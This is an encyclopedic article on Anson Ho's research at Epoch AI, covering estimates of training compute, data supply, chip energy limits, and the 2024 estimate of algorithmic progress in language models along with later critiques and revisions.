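# Anson Ho's research on algorithmic progress and AI automation

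## Anson Ho's career and his work on compute, data and hardware limits

Anson Ho is a senior researcher at Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the inputs and abilities of AI systems and uses them to forecast how the technology will develop. He was one of the seven members of its founding team in 2022. A paper from February of that year lists his affiliation as the University of St Andrews. He writes papers and reports, as well as essays for Epoch's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, and records podcast episodes. His Epoch AI profile page lists work from 2026 on the revenue of Chinese AI companies, the pay of star AI researchers and ways to track the automation of AI research.

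AI systems improve because developers use more computing power, train them on more data and find better algorithms. In his early work, nearly all of it with colleagues at Epoch, Ho measured computing power and data and looked for what might stop them growing.

### Measuring training compute

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it on text split into tokens, pieces of words that average about 0.8 of an English word, and gradually adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Scaling laws are formulas that relate loss to the number of parameters and the amount of training data. They make training compute, the total arithmetic used in training, one of the best predictors of a model's quality. The unit of compute is the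 floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication.

A short rule gives the figure for most language models:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, which is 2 FLOP per parameter. The training program then runs backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much compute, or another 4 FLOP per parameter. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020), which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

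Developers often don't disclose N and D, and the rule fails for some architectures, such as image networks, which use the same parameter many times in one pass. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (2022), by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, with Ho as the last of five authors, describes two ways to estimate compute in these cases. The first counts operations from the architecture. It multiplies the operations in one forward pass by three to include the backward pass, then by the number of training examples and the number of times training goes through them. For the original transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, the paper calculates 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token × 3 × 25,000 tokens per batch × 300,000 batches, or about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

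The second way starts from the hardware:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their advertised speed that chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. The guide recommended assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks; Epoch AI now treats 30–50% as typical of large runs. OpenAI said that training its ImageGPT model took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip. At an advertised speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 30% utilisation, that is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

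Counting operations is usually more accurate than the hardware method. A wrong guess about utilisation can put the hardware estimate off by a factor of two, since published figures range from about 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error, because chips run several times faster on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones. In a 2023 opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, *Please Report Your Compute*, Sevilla, Ho and Tamay Besiroglu asked developers to publish the total FLOP of each model's final training run.

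### Three eras of growth

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected estimates of training compute for 123 milestone systems dating back to 1952. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's co-founder and chief executive, led the work, and Ho was the third of six authors. They plotted the logarithm of training compute against publication date and fitted straight lines, whose slopes give doubling times. The estimates are rough, but they can still show a trend because errors of a factor of two matter little on a scale that spans twenty orders of magnitude.

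From 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months, close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010, as deep learning took off, the doubling time fell to 5.7 months. Starting in late 2015 with the Go program AlphaGo, large companies trained models with about a hundred times more compute than other models of the time. Sevilla and colleagues treated these as a separate "large-scale" trend with a doubling time of 9.9 months.

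That third trend had the weakest support. Its estimated doubling time of 9.9 months rested on 16 models, with an interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months, and the team had picked out the large-scale models by intuition before finding a statistical threshold that fitted the choice. They wrote that they were not confident in the distinction and that the slower growth might be noise. Later data support that doubt. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts growth for the most compute-intensive models at five times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, compared with 2.3 times a year under the 9.9-month trend. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, and on current trends there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

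### How long a training run can usefully last

One way to get more compute from the same chips is to let them run for longer. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when this stops paying; Ho was the last of four authors. Suppose a lab has a fixed budget and wants a model by a deadline T. Chips get cheaper, so the computing speed a dollar buys grows at a yearly rate g. If the lab buys its chips and starts at time S, each dollar yields

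F = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where H₀ is the speed per dollar at the outset. A later start raises the exponential term and shrinks the time left. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives the best length, T − S = 1/g. At that point, a further week of waiting would improve the chips by the same fraction that it cut from the run.

The same reasoning applies to anything else that improves while the lab waits, and the growth rates simply add up.

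| What improves during the wait | Combined growth rate per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and software | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, software and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| All three, with new chips added during the run | no simple sum | 10.2 months |

Their headline ceiling of 14 to 15 months comes from the row for hardware and software. If the lab can add new chips as its budget grows, it has no reason to delay starting until it has the money, and the best training run length returns to 3.6 years when only hardware and budgets improve. When software also improves, the best length falls to 10.2 months, because the lab more or less fixes its training recipe at the start, so starting early ties even the chips it buys later to older algorithms. Epoch added the last row in May 2026, after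 Sebastian DeLorenzo worked out the case.

In a later update, Epoch AI cut the ceiling to about nine months. It used the same formula, with software improving threefold a year and hardware price-performance improving 1.35 times a year. The natural logarithms of those rates add up to 1.40, which gives a ceiling of 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. The training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and at that rate it would reach the ceiling around May 2027, give or take two years. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, labs will need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

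The derivation gives the chips no value after the deadline, but a real lab then uses its cluster for the next model, so it has less reason to wait for better hardware. This difference has little effect on the result, because threefold software progress still implies a ceiling of about 11 months without the hardware term. The result depends mostly on the speed of algorithmic progress, and Ho and others estimated in 2024 that this progress halves compute needs every eight months.

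### The supply of text

A compute-optimal model, which reaches the lowest loss for its training compute, needs about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models need more text. Ho was the last of six authors on *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), Epoch's first forecast of when the text would run out. They expected developers to exhaust high-quality language data before 2026, with a median around 2024, and low-quality language data between 2030 and 2050. They polled Epoch staff and estimated only a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

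The predicted date for running out of high-quality text soon proved wrong. The team had estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming it was roughly half scraped web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. By then, other researchers had found that carefully filtered web text can be better for training than curated collections, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. They had also found that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss of benefit, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

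Villalobos, Ho and colleagues rebuilt the forecast on these findings in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), with Ho now second author. They start with the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and multiply by 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and a quarter of a token per byte. After accounting for uncertainty in these figures, their median estimate is 510 trillion tokens. They then keep the best 10–40% and multiply by three to five for repeated use. In its summary of the paper, Epoch AI estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

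They average two projections of demand. One extends the historical growth of datasets, 2.4 times a year. The other derives dataset size from expected training compute by substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND, which gives D = √(20C/6). In the median projection, demand reaches supply in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. A compute-optimal training run in 2028 would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 400 trillion tokens.

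Many developers "overtrain", though, meaning they train a smaller model on more text than is optimal because it is cheaper to run. Llama 3 70B was trained with ten times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Overtraining by a factor of five brings the date forward to 2027, and overtraining by a factor of a hundred brings it forward to 2025.

As of late 2026, the central forecast is on schedule but untested. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate Grok 3's training compute at around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 1/125 of the exhaustion point. Growth of five times a year would close that gap in three years, in early 2028. Dataset growth has not slowed either. In Stanford's 2025 AI Index, datasets for language models double every eight months, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026).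 The forecast is hard to check directly because several leading labs do not disclose how much text they use.

The forecast is still useful as an estimate of one resource, but it is now much less useful for predicting when AI progress might slow. Villalobos and colleagues did not claim that progress would end when the text ran out. They rated synthetic data, which models generate themselves, among the most promising substitutes, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Developers have since put much of their effort into post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's skills after it has learned to predict text. The reasoning methods they use there work best on problems with checkable answers. Developers can therefore improve a model without a matching increase in human text.

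### The energy limit of chips

Ho was lead author of *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which is about how many operations a CMOS chip could ever perform per joule of energy. CMOS is the transistor technology used in nearly all digital chips, including the Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip when the paper appeared.

Ho and colleagues trace the energy to two main sources. One is transistor switching, which uses the energy per switch times the number of switches per operation. The energy per switch has a physical minimum set by Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B × T × ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Reliable storage needs ten to a hundred times that minimum, and they settle on a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. To estimate the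 number of switches, they consider a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in each operation, so the minimum is 30. They allow up to 3,000 when control circuitry is included.

The other place is the wiring. Sending a signal means charging a wire, and the energy per operation is

E = C_L × L × N × V²

with C_L the capacitance per metre of wire, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged per operation and V the voltage. Smaller transistors mean shorter wires, but the capacitance per metre has hardly moved in fifteen years, and below about 0.1 volts they think complex logic would stop working reliably. Leakage, the current that trickles through idle transistors, turns out to be negligible in most cases.

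Because each quantity is uncertain, they repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and looked at the spread of results. The central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Assuming the energy cost grows with the square of the number of bits, this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the 1.4 × 10¹² that an H100 achieves.

The 207-fold estimate has a standard deviation of a factor of five, so anything from 40-fold to 1,000-fold is compatible with the calculation. The range for wiring alone spans nearly five orders of magnitude. The estimate also compares chips at equal precision. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could, on the same assumption, save up to another factor of 16. The limit applies only to conventional chips that turn the stored energy into heat at every switch. The analysis doesn't cover reversible computing,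 which recovers part of that energy, or optical and analogue designs.

When efficiency would reach this limit depends on how fast it improves. At the long-run trend that Ho and colleagues cite, a doubling every 2.7 years, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years. At 40% a year, the rate in Berg and Ho's later essay, it would take 16. Either way, efficiency would reach the limit well after the dates in the data forecast. The main consequence would be economic, because once efficiency stops improving, computation can't cost less than the electricity it uses, however cheap chips become. Running an H100 for five years used about $3,000 of electricity at 2023 prices, while the chip itself cost $30,000.

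### Two essays on the next scale-up

Posts in Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, are shorter and more opinionated than Epoch's papers, and the newsletter's page states that they reflect their authors' views, not necessarily Epoch's. In July 2025, Ho and Arden Berg, an economics student at the University of Chicago, estimated in the newsletter what a US national AI project could achieve if it pooled private computing resources and spent at the rate of the Apollo programme. Apollo's spending peaked at about 0.8% of US GDP, equivalent to $244 billion a year in today's economy. Three years of spending at that rate, with chips improving by 30% a year and a final run of 100 days, would buy about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

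As a cross-check, Berg and Ho extrapolated Nvidia's sales and estimated the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which they convert to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. (Under the first calculation's assumptions, 27 million H100s would give closer to 1.8 × 10²⁹.) Their headline estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI's earlier report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* had found that runs of that size would be feasible by 2030 without a national project, with electricity as the first constraint. Berg and Ho estimated that the power demand would be 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption. They thought government backing could secure it, since companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027.

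The estimate depends heavily on pooling, as construction since then shows. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have capacity for over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. Over 100 days that is roughly 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about a thirteenth of what Berg and Ho had in mind. They also acknowledge that money and chips are not the only constraints, because labs normally work up to a new scale through a series of test runs, and a thousandfold jump in under three years leaves little time for them.

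The other essay, from September 2025, addresses why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, when each new generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the last. (Ho's authorship is unconfirmed.) Epoch AI attributes the drop to new post-training methods that teach models to reason step by step. Until 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times more compute on pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) than on post-training. The new methods made post-training so productive that a lab could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In the essay's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training match the performance that previously took $200 million of pre-training with the same post-training budget.

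OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but that would have required more experiments and post-training data than it had time for while Anthropic was ahead in coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an Epoch analyst who commented on a draft of the essay, similarly says he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster. OpenAI's overall spending on compute for research and development still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, most of it outside the final training runs.

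The essay forecast that post-training would soon grow too large to scale up cheaply, and that GPT-6 would therefore probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that training took more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell units, according to *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), published by the Chinese gaming site 3DM. The hardware method from the 2022 guide allows a rough estimate. Running 100,000 chips for 100 days at the speed of an H100 and 30% utilisation comes to 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast, which would put GPT-6 above Grok 3, the largest run Epoch knew of in mid-2025. The forecast therefore looks right, though the length of the run is a guess.

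## The 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress in language models

Language models improved after 2012 partly because labs used more compute and data. Researchers also found better architectures, training methods and datasets, which let labs reach the same performance with less training compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calls this fall in compute requirements algorithmic progress, and estimates that it halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Ho and Tamay Besiroglu were joint first authors, with seven co-authors from Epoch, MIT and Northeastern University. The team released a preprint in March 2024 and presented a revised version that December at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

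Ho and his coauthors measure progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference year. If better software cuts the compute needed for some level of performance to a tenth, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP, because the old software would have needed that much to match it. With training compute held fixed, effective compute doubles in the time it takes the compute requirement to halve.

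A simple way to measure such gains is to pick one level of performance and track how much compute models need to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that the compute needed halved every 16 months. But the result depends heavily on the level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated halving times ranging from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to 0.7 months at 88%. They avoided having to choose a level by fitting one formula to all the models at once, which gave a halving time of about nine months. Ho and his co-authors adapted that approach to language models.

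### The data

Ho and colleagues collected results for over 400 language models, mostly from about 200 published papers, and ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. Each result is a perplexity on one of three standard texts: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20, which corresponds to a loss of about 3, means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers have reported these scores for many years, so Ho and colleagues could compare old models with new ones.

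The analysis also needs each model's publication date, number of parameters and dataset size, which were all available for only 231 models. Papers often report several variants of one design, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is, so the main fit uses at most three models per paper. This limit removed about 50 more models. The team also left out some kinds of model that probably follow different scaling laws, such as those that look up text in a database and those that learn by imitating a larger model.

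### From a scaling law to a halving time

The method starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, and N and D are the number of parameters and the dataset size, as before. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite model and finite data, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly those terms shrink as N and D grow.

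To add progress over time, Ho and colleagues replace N and D with effective quantities that grow exponentially with the publication date Y:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates at which models get better at using parameters and data. If both rates are positive, a later model performs as if it were larger and had more data than it really did. With these quantities, the scaling law becomes

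L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−αa(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−βb(Y − Y₀))

The dataset supplies L, N, D and Y for every model, and a computer searches for the constants that fit them best. Effective data doubles when e^(b(Y − Y₀)) equals 2, which takes T_D = ln 2 / b years. For parameters, the doubling time is T_N = ln 2 / a. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and its doubling time T_C follows from

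1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

The published constants for data are β = 0.030 and βb = 0.038, so b is 1.27 and effective data doubles every 6.6 months. For parameters, the constants are α = 0.083 and αa = −0.001, so a is about −0.01 and efficiency hardly changes. The two rates add up to 1.25, so the combined doubling time is also about 6.6 months. The paper's figure is 6.1 months, the median after refitting the formula to 100 random resamples of the data.

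Taken at face value, these constants imply that nearly all the progress came from better use of data. Ho considers that weak evidence. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he writes that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to parameters instead. The total was much more stable, because fits with a higher value of a tend to have a lower value of b.

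The formula also makes efficiency depend only on the date, so it treats all labs as having equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill (2025) later challenged this assumption in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*.

### Choosing among 90 versions of the formula

Progress could reasonably act in such a formula through parameters, data or both, and the constants could differ between benchmarks or between transformers and older designs. Ho and colleagues tried 15 structures, each with six strengths of regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme values of the constants), for a total of 90 versions. They compared the versions by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they removed one language model from the data, fitted the formula to the rest, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for every model.

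They chose structure 7, which gives each benchmark its own A and B but uses the same exponents and rates of progress for all of them. It sets E to zero because they could not estimate E reliably from the data; including it changed the halving time only slightly, to 5.4 months. Structure 10 predicted slightly better, but it has more constants and a separate rate of progress for each benchmark. Structure 7 explains about 91% of the variation in held-out results. Its average squared error is about 0.047, compared with 0.063 for a similar formula without progress over time, so the publication date helps predict the results.

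The comparison is less decisive about what form progress takes. Better algorithms might change the exponents α and β, making their benefit depend on the size of the training run. The team found that a structure with progress only through changing exponents did about as well as one with no progress, and concluded that this effect was negligible. But the data can't rule out that transformers scale differently. In the published results, a structure with separate exponents for transformers has an error of 0.044, slightly lower than structure 7's, although the team ranks structure 7 higher in the paper's text.

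A simpler formula that used total compute in place of N and D gave halving times of only one to five months. The team rejected it because it does not account for the balance between N and D. It would predict the same performance from a one-parameter model trained on 10²⁴ tokens as from a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens.

### The estimates and their uncertainty

The preprint and the conference paper each contain several estimates, which are easy to confuse.

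| Version and estimate | Halving time | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred structure | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) |
| Preprint, ten best versions combined | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 (95%) |
| Preprint, abstract | 8 months | 5 to 14 (95%) |
| Conference paper, preferred structure | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) |
| Conference paper, structures combined | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 (90%) |
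| Conference paper, abstract | 8 months | 2 to 22 (90%) |

Between the two versions, the team rechecked the data, corrected errors and changed how they combined the structures. However, the interval in the abstract widened mainly because the conference version includes disagreement between structures. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues used the interval from their preferred structure, which leaves out the possibility that the structure itself is wrong. The conference interval is therefore the better guide to how much the data can establish.

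Most of the team's other checks gave somewhat faster progress. Allowing for differences in vocabulary between models gave 5.5 months, and allowing for similarities between models from the same paper gave 4.5. About 85% of the models had trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text, and a fit to these alone gave 5.7 months. Results were less stable when the team measured training data by the number of tokens a model processed, including repeats, instead of by dataset size. The median fell to 3.0 months, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 22.

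Direct comparisons between models suggest slower progress. The compute requirement halved every 11.7 months among models that roughly matched Megatron-LM, from 2019, and every 16.6 months among those that matched a later model, ALiBi. Each comparison uses only a few models, but both results fall outside the preferred structure's interval, which is a good reason to rely on the wider interval.

### The 22,000-fold gain

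The paper's most quoted figure is an estimate that algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. It comes from extrapolating the 7.5-month halving time across the whole period, which starts in 2014 because the earliest model with known training compute dates from that year. Nine years contain 108 months, or 14.4 halvings, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. The yearly rate is 2^(12/7.5), or about threefold.

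Small differences in the halving time greatly change the estimated gain over nine years. The preferred structure's halving time of 6.1 months would give a gain of about 210,000-fold, ten times the 22,000-fold total. A halving time of 22.5 months would give only 28-fold, while 1.7 months would give about 10¹⁹-fold, though Ho and colleagues are sceptical of estimates that fast. The threefold yearly rate is therefore a rough central estimate, and the 22,000-fold total is too uncertain to justify two significant figures.

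Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, according to the paper's text, or 17 million-fold according to its chart. Multiplying a million by 22,000 gives 22 billion-fold growth in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounted for 58% of that growth, or 62% using the chart's figure.

### Dividing the credit between scale and algorithms

Effective compute measures inputs, so to find out how much each factor improved performance, the team used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. One can start from an old model and use the fitted formula to predict the improvement from more parameters, then more data, then better efficiency. Because the factors interact, a different order would give each one a different share of the total. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible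 orders.

Ho and colleagues compared GPT-3 with a 2012 recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They attribute 50.2% of the improvement to more parameters, 26.0% to more data and 24.4% to more efficient use of data. (These figures add up to slightly more than 100%.) Scaling up parameters and data therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the gain. Across all the pairs of models they compared, they attribute 60–95% of the gain to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms. In the final table, the share from algorithms ranges from 5.0%, between an early transformer and GPT-2, to 43.8%, between recurrent networks from 2012 and 2016.

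These percentages come from a single best fit, without uncertainty intervals, and the paper presents them as illustrations. They suggest that algorithms contributed a smaller share of later improvements. Besiroglu told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that the rate of algorithmic progress had most likely stayed roughly constant while compute grew faster. The team looked for a change in the rate of progress at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and found a marked difference only for 2017, when progress appeared to speed up. The team could not reliably detect smaller changes with its data.

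### The gain from the transformer

The team estimated the separate contribution of only one architecture, the transformer. They added a constant to the formula that multiplies every transformer's predicted loss by the same factor, between 0 and 1. They fitted the formula to 103 transformers and 127 other models and estimated that the transformer reduces loss by 5.4%. Achieving the same reduction with compute alone would take a large increase, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows.

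Ho and colleagues converted the reduction into compute by calculating how much smaller a transformer's N and D could be while still matching an older design. The resulting compute-equivalent gain is 9.6-fold for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 23% of the 22,000-fold gain, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Three of the other structures gave much larger gains. The estimate may also depend on the benchmark, since transformers have a greater advantage on long passages and the analysis doesn't control for length.

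The team also calculated the benefit of the Chinchilla scaling law, which showed developers how to balance parameters and data better. Following it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.25 at GPT-2's scale and 1.6 at the scale of Google's much larger PaLM. The law is a small example of a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its efficiency gain grows with training compute.

### Limits the paper acknowledges

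Ho and colleagues did not observe a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, anywhere in their dataset. Researchers in 2014 didn't train very large models, so there is no old model of modern size to compare with a new one. Some recent innovations may also do little or nothing in small models, where older designs can be more efficient than transformers. The estimate therefore doesn't show that a lab could apply every modern technique to a tiny model and match a model thousands of times larger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later tested this dependence on scale by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

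Another problem is that models grew larger while algorithms improved. Model size and publication date were correlated closely enough to make it uncertain how much of the progress came from larger models and how much from better algorithms. A perfect correlation would have made the two effects impossible to separate statistically.

The formula also can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data. In one experiment the team cites, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a model's training data, without enlarging the dataset, cut its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. The team estimates that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change equaled more than three years of progress. They expect this particular effect to distort only a few of their results but accept that the measured gains include improvements in data quality.

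Finally, the estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out later improvements such as better fine-tuning and chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes intermediate steps before answering. Ho told MIT CSAIL that the approach doesn't measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics, which developers can train models to do. The data also end in 2023, before reasoning training became a major part of AI development. The paper doesn't forecast progress after that. Progress could slow if researchers have already found the easiest improvements, or speed up as more money and people go into finding new ones.

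## Criticism of the estimate and Ho's later revisions

Some critics of the 2024 paper think its estimate of threefold yearly progress is too high, and others think it is too low. Several also argue that the gains came mainly from larger training runs or better data, and that new algorithms contributed little. Ho accepted much of this in his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, where he switched to the term "software progress" because better data may explain much of the gain.

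### Differences between labs

Parker Whitfill, who has also written with Ho, argued that the estimate is biased because the 2024 formula assumes that every lab has equally good software. If labs with better software also train larger models, the fit attributes some of the software's benefit to size and understates progress. It overstates progress if small models tend to be published only when their software is unusually good, because the fit then underestimates the effect of compute.

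Whitfill's analysis suggests that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower, which would make the halving time six years instead of eight months. Ho concedes in his essay for Epoch AI that the assumption is clearly false and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". But Whitfill's own later estimate, with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, was again threefold progress a year, with an interval from twofold to fortyfold. The objection therefore makes the 2024 rate less certain but does not show that progress was slow.

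### Catching up with the frontier

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) found much faster progress among models from 2023 to 2025. Scher combined Epoch's estimates of training compute with scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. For each score, he selected the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. He then plotted the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fitted a line, whose slope gives the yearly fall in compute.

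The median slope was a 16-fold fall in the compute requirement per year. Weighting the slopes by how much Scher trusted each score gave an average of about 60-fold, which means the requirement halved every two months. After also considering other studies, he expected about 20-fold progress over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Each line depends on only a few models, so the slopes are noisy, and one of them implied 30,000-fold progress a year. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and which performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, over a year.

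Scher measured catch-up progress, which is the fall in compute needed to match a level some lab has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement beyond the best existing models that better software makes possible. Catching up is easier because a later developer can copy known methods or use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with only 3% of the training compute, but its developers needed BERT to make it. Scher's rate is therefore a better guide to how soon smaller developers can match today's best models than to how fast those models will improve. Scher's estimate also covers later years than the 2024 estimate and includes some post-training, so both rates could be roughly right.

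### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, including Neil Thompson, a co-author of the 2024 paper, tried to work out which innovations could add up to the 22,000-fold gain. They started with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its effect. They trained small transformers with different components and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss.

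Most of the changes saved less than a factor of two in compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs (the leading recurrent networks of the time) to transformers, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The team then added published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. This brought the total to about 76-fold, nearly 300 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

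Next, they trained models of different sizes and found that loss falls faster with compute in transformers than in LSTMs. In the version of the results that Ho discusses, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a transformer at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Modern transformers and transformers with 2017-style components improved with scale at almost the same rate. The transformer therefore looks like a scale-dependent innovation, unlike most later changes to its design.

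The team extrapolated these trends to the compute used by notable models in 2023. In the latest version of the paper, the total gain is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla scaling law a factor of 3.7 and everything else a factor of about 2.6. The first two, both scale-dependent innovations, account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

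The extrapolation is the weakest part of this argument. The transformer experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM experiments below 10¹⁷, yet Ho's essay discusses results extended to 10²³. A power law through the two measured gaps makes the LSTM's disadvantage grow as compute to the power 0.42, which puts it at about 14,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. Reducing that exponent by a quarter would cut the result to about 2,800-fold. The total has already changed between versions of the paper, and Gundlach and colleagues put it at 6,930-fold in their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. The split is more stable, because the two scale-dependent innovations still account for most of the gain when the team varies the difference in exponents by 25% either way. But researchers have tuned transformers at large scales far more than LSTMs, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

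If the finding holds, it changes the meaning of a yearly rate of progress. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a field that switches to transformers in 2018 and then only makes them bigger. He argues that if their advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold by 2025, the 2024 method would record another tenfold gain in algorithmic progress, although nobody had improved an algorithm since 2018. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which the measured efficiency of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

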